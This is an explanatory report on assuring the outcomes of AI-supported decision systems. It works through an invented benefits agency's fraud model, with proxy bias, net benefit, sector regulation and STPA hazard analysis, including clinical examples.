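# Outcome-level assurance for AI-supported high-stakes decision systems

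## What it means to assure outcomes and not only the model

AI models now help agencies, banks, courts and hospitals decide who receives a benefit, a loan, parole or a treatment. The model usually supplies a score, a label or a summary, and a person or a rule turns that into a decision. Outcome-level assurance means producing and checking evidence that the whole decision system gives acceptable results for the people it affects. This system includes the model, the records that feed it, the screen on which a caseworker reads its output, the caseworker, the letter sent afterwards and the process for correcting mistakes.

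Evidence of this kind is scarce, even in medicine, where trials are routine. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports a search for trials and publications on every AI-enabled device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 5, 2025. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. The search covered one trial registry and one journal index, so it probably missed some work, but it would have to have missed a great deal for such evidence not to be scarce.

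A *decision system is* the model together with the data, interface, people, rules and follow-up that turn its output into a decision and an action. An *outcome* is what happens to the people or things the decision affects. For example, a fraud score of 0.8 is a model output, holding the claim is a decision, and a family missing its rent because the money did not arrive is an outcome.

### An invented benefits agency

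In an invented example, a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. A model scores every claim and flags 5,000 as suspect. Caseworkers review the flagged claims and decide which to hold, stopping payment while someone investigates. Of the flagged claims, they hold 90% of the fraudulent ones and 40% of the honest ones. The agency pays all other claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
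|---|---|---|---|
| Claims received | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the model | 1,400 | 3,600 | 5,000 |
| Held by caseworkers | 1,260 | 1,440 | 2,700 |
| Paid | 740 | 96,560 | 97,300 |

The usual measures of a model can be read off the first two rows. *Sensitivity* (or recall) is the share of real cases that the model finds, here 1,400 of 2,000, or 70%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 1,400 of 5,000, or 28%. A *false positive* is a case that the model flags wrongly, and there are 3,600, or 3.7% of honest claims. *Calibration* is how well the model's scores match actual frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 claims a 30% chance of fraud, about 30 of them will be fraudulent.

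Plain accuracy, the share of all claims that the model sorts correctly, is 95.8% here. A model that flagged nothing would score 98%, because fraud is rare. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends calculating accuracy separately for each sub-population and comparing the test data with the data that the system will process in operation.

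The whole system stops 1,260 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims, or 63%, and 53% of the claims it holds are honest. The model's measures alone are not enough to calculate either figure, because both also depend on the caseworkers' rates of 90% and 40%. The caseworkers spare 2,160 honest claimants whom the model had flagged, but they also let through 140 fraudulent claims that it had caught.

### From input data to appeal

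Seven links connect the agency's records to a claimant's bank account, and people can make a different kind of claim about each link.

| Link | At the agency | A claim someone could make |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | Income, address and payment records | The records are current and belong to the right person |
| Model output | A fraud score and a flag | On last year's claims, the flag finds at least 70% of fraud |
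| Display | The caseworker's screen | Caseworkers can tell what a flag means and see the facts behind it |
| Human decision | Hold or pay | Caseworkers release most of the honest claims that the model flags |
| Action | The payment system stops the money | The hold falls on the right claim and ends when a caseworker lifts it |
| Outcome | Fraud losses, missed rent | The agency loses less to fraud than under its old process, with no more hardship among honest claimants |
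| Appeal | The claimant challenges the hold | A person wrongly held can learn why, and gets the money within a stated time |

Good evidence for one row does little for the next. A precise flag is no help if the payment system holds the wrong claim.

A claim also has to be specific enough that evidence could show it to be false. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies of how to audit whether AI systems still work when conditions change. They ask that every robustness claim specify what is being assessed, the condition under which it must perform and the criterion for passing. Evidence from one condition does not establish the claim under another. An outcome claim might be that, over a year of ordinary caseload, the agency as a whole holds no more than 1% of honest claims. The invented agency would not meet that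 criterion, because it held 1,440 of 98,000 honest claims, or about 1.5%.

Even for the model alone, a headline accuracy score is an incomplete measure. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested the language model GPT-4o on sorting 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable configurations of the prompt and output format. Accuracy against human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. A rule for referring doubtful answers to a human reviewer, applied with the same cut-off, referred 0.9% of answers under one configuration and 41.0% under another.

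The experiment involved sorting parliamentary questions, which harms nobody, and included no actual reviewers. But at a benefits agency, the same pattern would mean that two versions of a model with nearly identical test scores put different people's payments on hold, and that one version sends caseworkers more referrals than they can handle. Yorke also observes that making a human responsible for the final decision does not establish what justifies relying on the account the AI gives that human in the first place.

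### Assurance and its several names

Assurance means producing and checking evidence that justifies confidence in a stated claim about a system. Engineering standards have long used similar wording. NIST, the US standards institute, adapts one international definition as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a demanding definition, under which people must have good reason to believe that a system will show certain harmful behaviours never or very rarely, with "rarely" defined by a number, such as once in a million uses. Engineers often set out the reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to claim.

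AI policy tends to use "assurance" more loosely. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems", and acknowledges that technical standards for it are still developing. "Trustworthiness" is a problematic target because the term doesn't specify what someone is claiming or what the claim is about.

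*Model-level assurance* covers claims about the model alone, such as its accuracy, calibration or robustness on test data. *Outcome-level assurance* covers claims about the results of the whole decision system under the conditions in which it is used. At the agency, the 70% sensitivity is a model-level claim and the 63% is an outcome-level claim.

The term "outcome-level assurance" is not standard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call for "systems-level assurance". techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail* calls for attention to "whole-system, whole-lifecycle risk". Others use the term "socio-technical assurance", which counts people and organisations as part of the system.

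These terms are not quite synonyms, because writers draw the system's boundary in different places. Owotogbe and colleagues define an AI-enabled system as a software system, which at the agency would end at the caseworker's screen. *AI Safety* (2026) uses "system-level" for the software, permissions and oversight through which a model acts. *Accountability Is A Design Property* (Cockburn, 2026) goes further and treats humans as part of the system rather than a failsafe outside it, and appeal and remedy as things to design in. Cockburn's boundary comes closest to what a claimant experiences. Anyone told that a product has "system-level assurance" would do well to check which people, if any, the system includes.

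### Safe AI and the safe use of AI

There are two broad ways to gain confidence in a system that contains AI. The first is to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in guardrails and testing. The second is to treat the AI as a component that nobody fully understands and surround it with checks, limits and backups that people do understand, so that confidence in the whole system rests on those safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby call these the trustworthiness and dependability perspectives. They also use the labels "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", taken from *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), and they prefer the second approach.

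One reason is that testing alone cannot practically establish very low failure rates. If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing is only about even. Commercial aircraft need critical failure rates of around one in a billion hours, so testing alone would take a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. Engineers can avoid such long tests for conventional flight software because they understand how it works. If they already have strong grounds to think that a design contains few faults, *n* hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10*n* more. Developers of a trained model lack such grounds because they arrive at it by experiment and cannot inspect its workings in the same way.

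This matters less to a benefits agency than to an airline, because wrongful holds affect about 15 in every 1,000 honest claims, which is often enough to measure without a century of observation. Bloomfield and Rushby allow that systems without immediate, high-rate hazards to life may need only modest confidence, which statistically valid testing could supply. By this they mean tests sampled at random from real operating conditions, with a correct way of judging each result. They consider typical AI benchmarks to fall short of this standard.

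The other reasons in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) apply better here. Safety depends on both the system and its surroundings, because that is where the harm occurs. With the same error rate, the agency's model would do much more damage if a hold lasted three months instead of two days. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never software on its own, because software's safety depends on the system around it. Complex systems also fail when parts that each work as specified combine badly, and people miss such failures when they examine only the equipment or the algorithm. One example they give of a failure that arose wholly or partly in this way is the UK Horizon scandal, in which the Post Office prosecuted innocent branch managers based on evidence from its accounting system.

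Winther and Fredriksen also argue that making the AI itself provably safe means restricting it, which reduces the benefit of using it. In a car, they suggest, AI can run the adaptive cruise control while radar and simple rules prevent collisions. If the AI performs badly, the ride gets worse but the car still stops. Their paper covers physical machinery and leaves out how people interact with AI, which is a large omission for anyone deciding benefit claims. A benefits agency also has no equivalent of radar for detecting whether a claimant is honest. Some of its safeguards could still be very simple, though, such as a rule that no hold may last beyond a fixed number of days without a fresh review.

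Bloomfield and Rushby sometimes go further and call the alignment of opaque models intractable. Their two-page position paper doesn't establish that, and in their longer report they place the two perspectives on a spectrum and see merit in both. Outcome-level assurance doesn't depend on the stronger claim. Work on the model is still useful, because caseworkers can't wrongly hold an honest claim that never reaches them.

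The safe-use approach gets harder as AI makes up more of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a continuum from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything". A self-driving car is near the first end, with plenty of conventional engineering around the AI to guard it. Systems that use AI for one specific purpose, such as logistics, come next. Engineers can work out from that purpose which harms to look for and how rare they must be. Further along, the system is a thin wrapper around a general-purpose language model. It inherits the model's general fallibilities, developers tend to put the protections inside the model that needs checking, and any outside check probably needs AI too. For instance, a guard against racial bias may have to infer race from other data if the records omit it. General-purpose agents that can do almost any office task are at the far end, and it is difficult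 even to specify what a correct result would be for them.

At the agency, the caseworkers are the guard, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that people make reliable guards. Reviewers are prone to *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output without enough independent checking. People and AI also form different pictures of the same situation, which makes each a poor judge of the other. Cockburn asks whether the human could "competently, reliably, and authoritatively change the outcome", which requires time, training, authority and a view of what the system is doing. A person reviews every flag at the agency, yet 40% of the honest flagged claims still end in a hold.

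Suppose the agency replaced its fraud score with a language model that read the whole file, wrote the summary and recommended a decision. The caseworker would still make the final decision, but most of what the caseworker knew about the claim would come from the model under review.

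## Stating what good performance means for a decision

Nobody can judge the agency's results without first deciding what good results would be. If the agency skips that step, it will end up defining good results by whatever data it happens to have, which may be a poor definition.

### Writing the standard before seeing the results

The first step is to name the decision, such as "holding a claim". "Detecting fraud" is not a decision, because a detected fraud could lead to a phone call, a hold or a prosecution. Naming the decision makes it easier for the agency to list the people it affects: the claimant, the claimant's children, a landlord waiting for rent and the taxpayers who fund the benefit.

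The agency then needs a *comparator*, the practice it will judge the system against. This could be its current process, a simple rule without AI (such as checking every claim above a certain amount) or no checking at all. A comparator that nobody would adopt can make a system look better or worse than it is.

The rest of the standard might look like this.

| Part of the standard | What the agency might write |
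|---|---|
| Decision | Stop payment on a claim while someone investigates |
| Comparator | The present process, on the same mix of claims |
| Benefit | Fraudulent claims stopped, and the money they would have cost |
| Harm | Honest claims held, and the missed rent and debts that follow |
| Distribution | Wrongful holds per 1,000 honest claims, by age, disability, ethnicity and region |
| Delay | Days from claim to payment for honest claimants, including the slowest 5% |
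| Reversibility | Share of wrongful holds that the agency fully makes good, and how soon |
| Time horizon | Twelve months from the date of each claim |
| Thresholds | The worst acceptable figure on each measure, who set it and when |

Delay and reversibility need their own rows because a simple count of wrongful holds gives the same weight to a hold that ends after two days with an apology and one that ends in an eviction.

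The time horizon also changes the answer. If the agency tallies its results after 30 days, it will count every stopped payment as a saving and miss the money it pays back after appeals. But with a longer horizon, the agency has to wait for its answer, and in the meantime it may have to rely on measures of how well caseworkers make and record their decisions.

The agency should set its thresholds before anyone sees results, because afterwards it is easy to find a standard that the system happens to meet. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* gives the example of a model used to decide on cancer biopsies. Doctors typically want a biopsy when the chance of cancer is around 10%, and at that threshold the model would do more harm than taking a biopsy from everyone. An investigator could still write that it "showed net benefit over a wide range of threshold probabilities". By contrast,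 *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots results for thresholds from 5% to 95% but interprets only the prespecified range of 5% to 30%.

A minimum on a single measure is not enough. The agency could meet a requirement to stop at least 70% of fraud by holding every claim. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to requiring a cancer model to find at least 90% of cases. The same 90% can require very different cut-offs for treatment, depending on how common the disease is and how often the model raises false alarms.

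Setting thresholds means deciding how much harm to honest people is acceptable, so the model's vendor and the agency's data team shouldn't do it. A senior official who answers for both fraud losses and wrongful holds could set them after hearing from claimants. An official who answers only for the losses has a reason to tolerate too many wrongful holds.

### When a proxy replaces the outcome

Many of the measures in such a standard will be proxies for something harder to measure. A well-known example of a proxy failing comes from US healthcare in the 2010s.

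*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that helped a large academic hospital choose patients for a programme of extra care, with dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The study used records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

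The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. This seemed reasonable because sicker people generally cost more to treat. The developers had left race out of the input data, and the cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995.

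Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the automatic cut-off, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less. As possible explanations, Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on barriers to care for poorer patients and on mistrust and bias between Black patients and their doctors. Whatever the causes, even an accurate prediction of cost would understate Black patients' needs.

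To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Both figures are shares of the people selected, but the paper's abstract calls them the percentage "of Black patients receiving additional help", which sounds as if nearly half of all Black patients would have entered the programme.

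They then trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted total costs, 14.1% were Black. The share was 21.0% for the model that predicted avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for the one that predicted active chronic conditions. But the chronic-condition model's highest-ranked patients accounted for only 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model. A hospital that mainly wanted to find expensive patients would prefer the total-cost model, so a hospital has to decide what the programme is for before choosing a model.

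The doctors in the process corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. These figures apply to the product as it was then, and Obermeyer and colleagues were already working with the manufacturer on an improved version.

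Chronic conditions are also a proxy. The hospital wanted to find the people whom extra care would help most. It assumed these were the people with the greatest needs, but some very sick patients might gain little from more appointments.

The benefits agency could easily make the same mistake. If its model learned from past cases of confirmed fraud, it predicts what investigators found, and they will have found more where they looked harder. A useful check is to ask how each measure could improve while things got worse for claimants. For example, appeals could fall because the agency makes fewer mistakes, or because people have given up.

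### Net benefit and the choice of comparator

Even with the right outcomes, the agency has to trade stopped frauds against wrongful holds. *Net benefit* puts both on one scale by subtracting the wrongful interventions, multiplied by a weight, from the correct ones:

net benefit = frauds stopped − (*w* × honest claims held)

Van Calster and colleagues also divide by the number of cases, which doesn't change which option scores highest. The weight *w* is the harm of one wrongful hold relative to the benefit of one stopped fraud. At a weight of 0.5, the harm of two wrongful holds equals the benefit of one stopped fraud.

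An official can find their own weight, *w*, by asking what probability of fraud, *t*, would be just high enough to justify a hold. At that probability, the expected benefit of the hold, which is *t* times the benefit of stopping a fraud, equals the expected harm, which is (1 − *t*) times the harm of a wrongful hold. This gives *w* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so an official who would hold a claim only if the chance of fraud were at least one in three has a weight of 0.5. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) suggests asking doctors the simpler question of how many patients, at most, they would send for biopsy to find one cancer.

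Compared with no checking, the agency's system has a net benefit of 1,260 − 1,440*w*, where *w* is the weight of a wrongful hold relative to a stopped fraud. The system is therefore better than no checking if *w* is less than 1,260/1,440, or 0.875.

But suppose the agency already checks claims without AI, and its current practice stops 800 frauds and wrongly holds 600 honest claims. The new system stops 460 more frauds and wrongly holds 840 more honest claims, which lowers the break-even weight to 460/840, or 0.548.

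| Weight of a wrongful hold | AI-supported system | Present practice | No checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 900 | 650 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 540 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 252 | 380 | 0 |
| 1 | −180 | 200 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −900 | −100 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.7, the AI-supported system is better than no checking but worse than the agency's current process. An evaluator who compared it only with no checking would recommend a change that makes things worse by the agency's own values. At a weight of 1.5, the agency would do best to stop checking.

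As with the biopsy question, the weight depends on how many claims an official would hold to stop one fraud. An official who would hold three has a weight of 0.5 and should choose the AI-supported system. One who would hold only two has a weight of 1 and should keep the present practice. Both can accept every figure in the table and still disagree, because the data don't measure how bad a wrongful hold is.

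Disagreement about how much weight to give each kind of error doesn't always matter. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to help surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable threshold for advanced surgery anywhere from 5% to 40%. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 needless advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated, while a 40% threshold means accepting 1.5. Across that whole range, using the model was better than giving advanced surgery to everyone or to no one, so clinicians who disagreed about the threshold could still agree on using the model.

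The model was sometimes only slightly better than giving every patient advanced surgery. At a 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44 per patient, compared with about 0.43 for advanced surgery for everyone.

Van Calster and colleagues state that accurate ranking and good calibration cannot justify using a model, because neither reflects the consequences of mistakes. However, they calculate net benefit from the model's classifications, as if surgeons always acted on them, so their figures are still model-level evidence. For the agency's model alone, the break-even weight compared with no checking would be 1,400/3,600, or 0.389, well below the 0.875 for the whole system.

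The caseworkers account for the difference, sparing 2,160 honest claimants a wrongful hold but missing 140 frauds. Leaving wages aside, their review is worthwhile if preventing a wrongful hold is worth at least about 0.065 (140/2,160) as much as stopping a fraud.

With a single weight, short and long holds count the same, so the agency would need a separate weight for each. The calculation also leaves out who bears the harm, so 1,440 wrongful holds spread across the country get the same score as 1,440 in one town.

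### What different sectors count as acceptable

Medicine usually aims to benefit the patient, and the same patient can often be harmed by either kind of mistake. A woman with an ovarian tumour could be harmed by a missed cancer or by needless surgery, so it makes sense to ask how she would weigh the two. At the benefits agency, stopping a fraud helps taxpayers while a wrongful hold harms an honest claimant, so any single weighting of the two mistakes is harder to defend.

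In defence, success usually means completing the mission. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists assessing military advantage as a step in constructing a scenario of use, and discusses safety-critical and mission-critical systems in an appendix. Mission success and safety can conflict. A targeting aid could help a unit achieve its objective and still misidentify civilians, so assessments need to measure harm as well as mission success, and operational tests have to cover both.

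The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" associated with models, which may come from decisions based on their output. Three US banking regulators issued it in April 2026 to replace their 2011 guidance on models. The guidance recommends outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's outputs with what happened. If errors are large or persistently fall outside the bank's own performance thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance also recommends "effective challenge" from experts with enough independence to criticise a model and enough standing to get it changed.

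Comparing predictions with real results is good practice, but it doesn't give customers outcome-level assurance. When a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage, it loses some interest, while the applicant may lose a home. The definition of model risk most naturally covers the bank's loss. SR 26-2 itself sets no enforceable standards, though other laws deal with discrimination in lending and supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

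The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional credit score but not a language model that summarises an applicant's file for a loan officer. Banks are supposed to manage the risks of these excluded systems through their general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a companion bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agency plans to ask for information on how banks use such AI. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that the old framework suited language models badly. It objects that the regulators removed the framework without replacing it, although examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor these systems.

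Public bodies owe people certain rights and remedies as well as good results. The US Office of Management and Budget counts a federal agency's use of AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety, even if a human oversees that decision. Agencies must test these uses before deployment and assess their impact, including the expected benefit compared with existing processes. They also have to monitor for harm, train staff and provide a consistent way to appeal. Unless they obtain a waiver, they must stop any use that does not comply.

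The deadline was April 3, 2026, and compliance was uneven. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements.

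So a lot depends on how agencies classify their own AI uses. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses by April. In September its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The federal personnel office has also taken a narrow view of the category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the office thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact.

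The invented benefits agency would have trouble making a similar argument. Its model only flags claims and caseworkers make the decisions, but they never hold a claim that the model hasn't flagged. The flag is therefore hard to describe as anything less than a principal basis for all 2,700 holds.

The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The duties for high-risk systems include human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once they apply, someone will still have to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate for withholding a person's income.

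### Whether good results are enough

On one view, a system that produces good enough results needs no further justification. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, discusses this view and its rivals in the debate over whether AI must be explainable in high-stakes settings. London, one defender of the view, points out that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work. Insisting on explanations at the expense of accuracy could leave some patients undiagnosed.

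Buijsman connects this position to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. On this account, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and a particular verdict is justified if the court followed the procedure, even if the verdict is wrong.

Equal treatment need not require explanations either. Krishnan, who is also on this side, argues that the distribution of outcomes is enough to reveal discrimination. The health-cost study partly supports that, because Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing outcomes across groups. But they had to compare the right outcomes, because the algorithm seemed fair when they looked at cost.

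Opposing writers argue that people are owed certain things however good the average outcomes are. Vredenburgh defends a right to informed self-advocacy, meaning that people should be able to present their interests, plan around the rules and challenge mistakes. Lazar argues that power over people needs democratic legitimacy, which even the best outcomes cannot supply. Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that defendants should have the opportunity to be heard even if the court would reach the right result without hearing them.

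This has some force at the agency. If a wrongful hold makes a family miss its rent, the agency can't justify that to the family by pointing out that it was right about 1,260 other claims. Someone who cares only about outcomes could reply that giving reasons and holding hearings takes caseworkers' time that the agency could use to shorten holds for everyone. Some claimants might well prefer a fast, accurate and unexplained decision to a slow, explained one.

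Buijsman argues that explanations matter even if only outcomes count, because the outcome depends on what people do with the AI's output. In one experiment he describes, people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were 55.5% accurate without AI and 53.9% accurate with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the advice, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. He also points out that claimants can't rebut reasoning that nobody can state, so mistakes last longer.

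The second argument is stronger. Buijsman acknowledges that common methods of explaining AI outputs, such as listing the features that most influenced a score, have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions. He thinks this is because the methods fail to give real understanding, and a few studies with explanations tailored to the task had better results. That is a reasonable reading, but for most systems the benefit of explanations that do give understanding is still a prediction. He also concedes that if an opaque system produces better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against it.

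He proposes giving the AI a role that lets people explain the final decision themselves. One example is a health insurer that automatically pays claims with high enough scores and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance. A person can then give reasons for every rejection. At the benefits agency, the model would clear 95,000 claims, and caseworkers would judge the other 5,000 from the file without seeing a score or recommendation.

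This would make it much easier to give claimants reasons and a proper hearing, although caseworkers might still guess why a file had reached them. It would not guarantee equal treatment. If the model sent honest claimants from one region to caseworkers twice as often as honest claimants from another, those in the first region would face more delay and more chances of a wrongful hold, however carefully each caseworker reasoned.

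The agency should probably require every system to provide reasons and a hearing and to limit differences between groups, then use net benefit to choose among those that do. If it accounted for these requirements in the net-benefit weight instead, stopping enough frauds could justify denying someone a hearing.

The conditions need to be as specific as the other thresholds, for example by requiring a written reason within five days of a hold. "Equal treatment" needs care because, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, a system cannot satisfy all the statistical definitions of fairness at once. The agency might require similar rates of wrongful holds among honest claimants in every group. It would then have to accept that groups with different rates of fraud may differ on other measures, such as the share of holds that are justified.

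## Tracing how a model's output becomes an outcome

The agency can count its 1,440 wrongful holds and still not know what to fix. An honest claimant might miss a rent payment because an employer's records were out of date, because a caseworker misread a flag, or because nobody lifted the hold after an investigator cleared the claim. Hazard analysis is a way to look for such causes before the system affects anyone.

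Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events that starts with a broken part or a human error. In the early 2000s, the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed that accidents can also come from interactions between people, software and equipment, even if each works as intended. She and John Thomas later turned this idea into a method called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA).

### STPA applied to a wrongful hold

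In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted the four steps of STPA to AI systems and wrote a guide for people who are not safety engineers.

The first step is to list the losses, meaning the things people value and could lose because of the system. The guide recommends listing four to six. At the agency, honest claimants could go without money they need, the public could lose money to fraud, claimants could lose the chance to challenge a decision, and private records could leak.

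The analyst then looks for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, "payment has stopped on an honest claim" is a hazard, and it leads to a loss if the claimant has no savings and rent is due. Claimants' savings lie outside the boundary of the analysis because the agency can't control them, but it can control which claims it holds and for how long.

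The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what constrains whom. The seven links in the first section ran in one direction, from the input data to the appeal. A control structure also includes the feedback each controller needs to act sensibly.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback the controller needs |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | Set caseworkers' targets and the time allowed per claim | Frauds missed and honest claims held |
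| Fraud model | Flags a claim or leaves it unflagged | Confirmed results of past claims |
| Caseworker | Holds or releases a claim | What the investigation found |
| Investigator | Clears a claim or confirms fraud | Documents and answers from the claimant |
| Payment system | Stops or pays the money | Confirmation that the money arrived |

The model is easy to misplace in this diagram. Rismani and colleagues point out that software meant only to advise becomes a controller if an organisation requires people to follow it. The agency has no such rule, but the model still controls most claims because caseworkers see only the 5,000 it flags. The other 95,000 are paid without a caseworker seeing them.

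In the third step, the analyst asks when each control action would be unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, shown here for the caseworker's hold.

| How the action can be unsafe | Example at the agency |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A caseworker releases a fraudulent claim |
| Somebody takes it when it is harmful | A caseworker holds an honest claim |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A caseworker holds a claim before checking a record that would have explained the flag |
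| It lasts too long or ends too soon | A hold continues for weeks after an investigator has cleared the claim |

An agency that considers only whether decisions were right or wrong can easily miss the fourth row, because the original hold could have been reasonable and the harm could have come entirely from the weeks that followed.

The last step is to work out why each unsafe action might happen. These explanations are called loss scenarios. A caseworker might hold an honest claim for any of these reasons:

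- The caseworker thinks a flag means that fraud is likely, although 72% of flagged claims are honest.
- Managers count the frauds that each caseworker misses but not the honest claims that each one holds.
- Nobody tells caseworkers how investigations end, so they never find out which of their holds were mistakes.
- The file combines the records of two people with the same name.
- The vendor updates the model, which then flags twice as many claims, and caseworkers have half as long for each.

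Rismani and colleagues consider the last kind of scenario, in which a system changes faster than its safeguards, specific to AI. Conventional STPA assumes that a system's capabilities stay fixed.

Most of these scenarios suggest a requirement. Even with the same model, the screen could show how many flagged claims turn out to be honest, and caseworkers could receive the result of every investigation.

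STPA does not estimate how often each scenario occurs, so the agency would still need data to decide which to deal with first. The result also depends on who does the analysis, since a team with no caseworkers probably wouldn't think of the targets.

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* describes a lighter method. The analyst draws the activities of the people and the AI side by side, marks each point where information passes between them, and asks how that exchange could fail. The next step is to trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In an invented air traffic control example, an AI recommends a new landing sequence that the controller can't understand in time. Possible causes include unusual data and a model that changes its answer after tiny changes in its input. The controller might start ignoring the AI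 or might follow its advice without understanding it, and these two reactions need different remedies.

### Hazard analyses of clinical AI

Rismani and colleagues tried their version of STPA on a model under development at a Dutch hospital. The model predicts late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in premature babies. The infection is hard to diagnose early because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions and laboratory tests detect it only once it is well advanced. Antibiotics given on suspicion have side effects. The hospital was running the model without letting it affect treatment, so the analysis covered how clinicians might use it.

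Rismani and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions in clinical use, in the doctor's orders to the laboratory, the doctor's treatment of the baby and the system's alarms to the doctor. An alarm could be missing, false or late, or alarms could be so frequent that doctors stop responding even to correct ones. They drew two control structures because the system has more control over doctors who must use it than over doctors who may ignore it.

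One hazard arises earlier, when training data is collected. Some measurements in a baby's record may exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on these could score well on past records by detecting the doctor's suspicion, but be no use as an early warning.

The analysis relied on published articles and conversations with two people who had helped build the model. It therefore lists plausible failures, which nobody has checked against what happens on the ward.

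*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies STPA to clinicians working with diagnostic AI. It identifies four losses, five hazards, 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. The hazards include relying too heavily on the AI, rejecting its advice too readily and misunderstanding its explanations. The paper derives six design guidelines from this analysis and presents a prototype screen that shows the clinician how far different methods of explaining the AI's diagnosis agree. Disagreement is meant to prompt a closer look.

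That warning may not work as intended. In a test on 40 images of skin lesions, two methods that highlight the important parts of an image had an average agreement of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hagiwara and colleagues count anything up to 0.4 as low. Their example of a case that should make a clinician pause scored 0.363, well above the average, so a warning set to catch it would probably appear on nearly every image and recreate the problem of too many alarms. They also didn't show that diagnoses are wrong more often when agreement is low, and no clinicians have tested the prototype yet.

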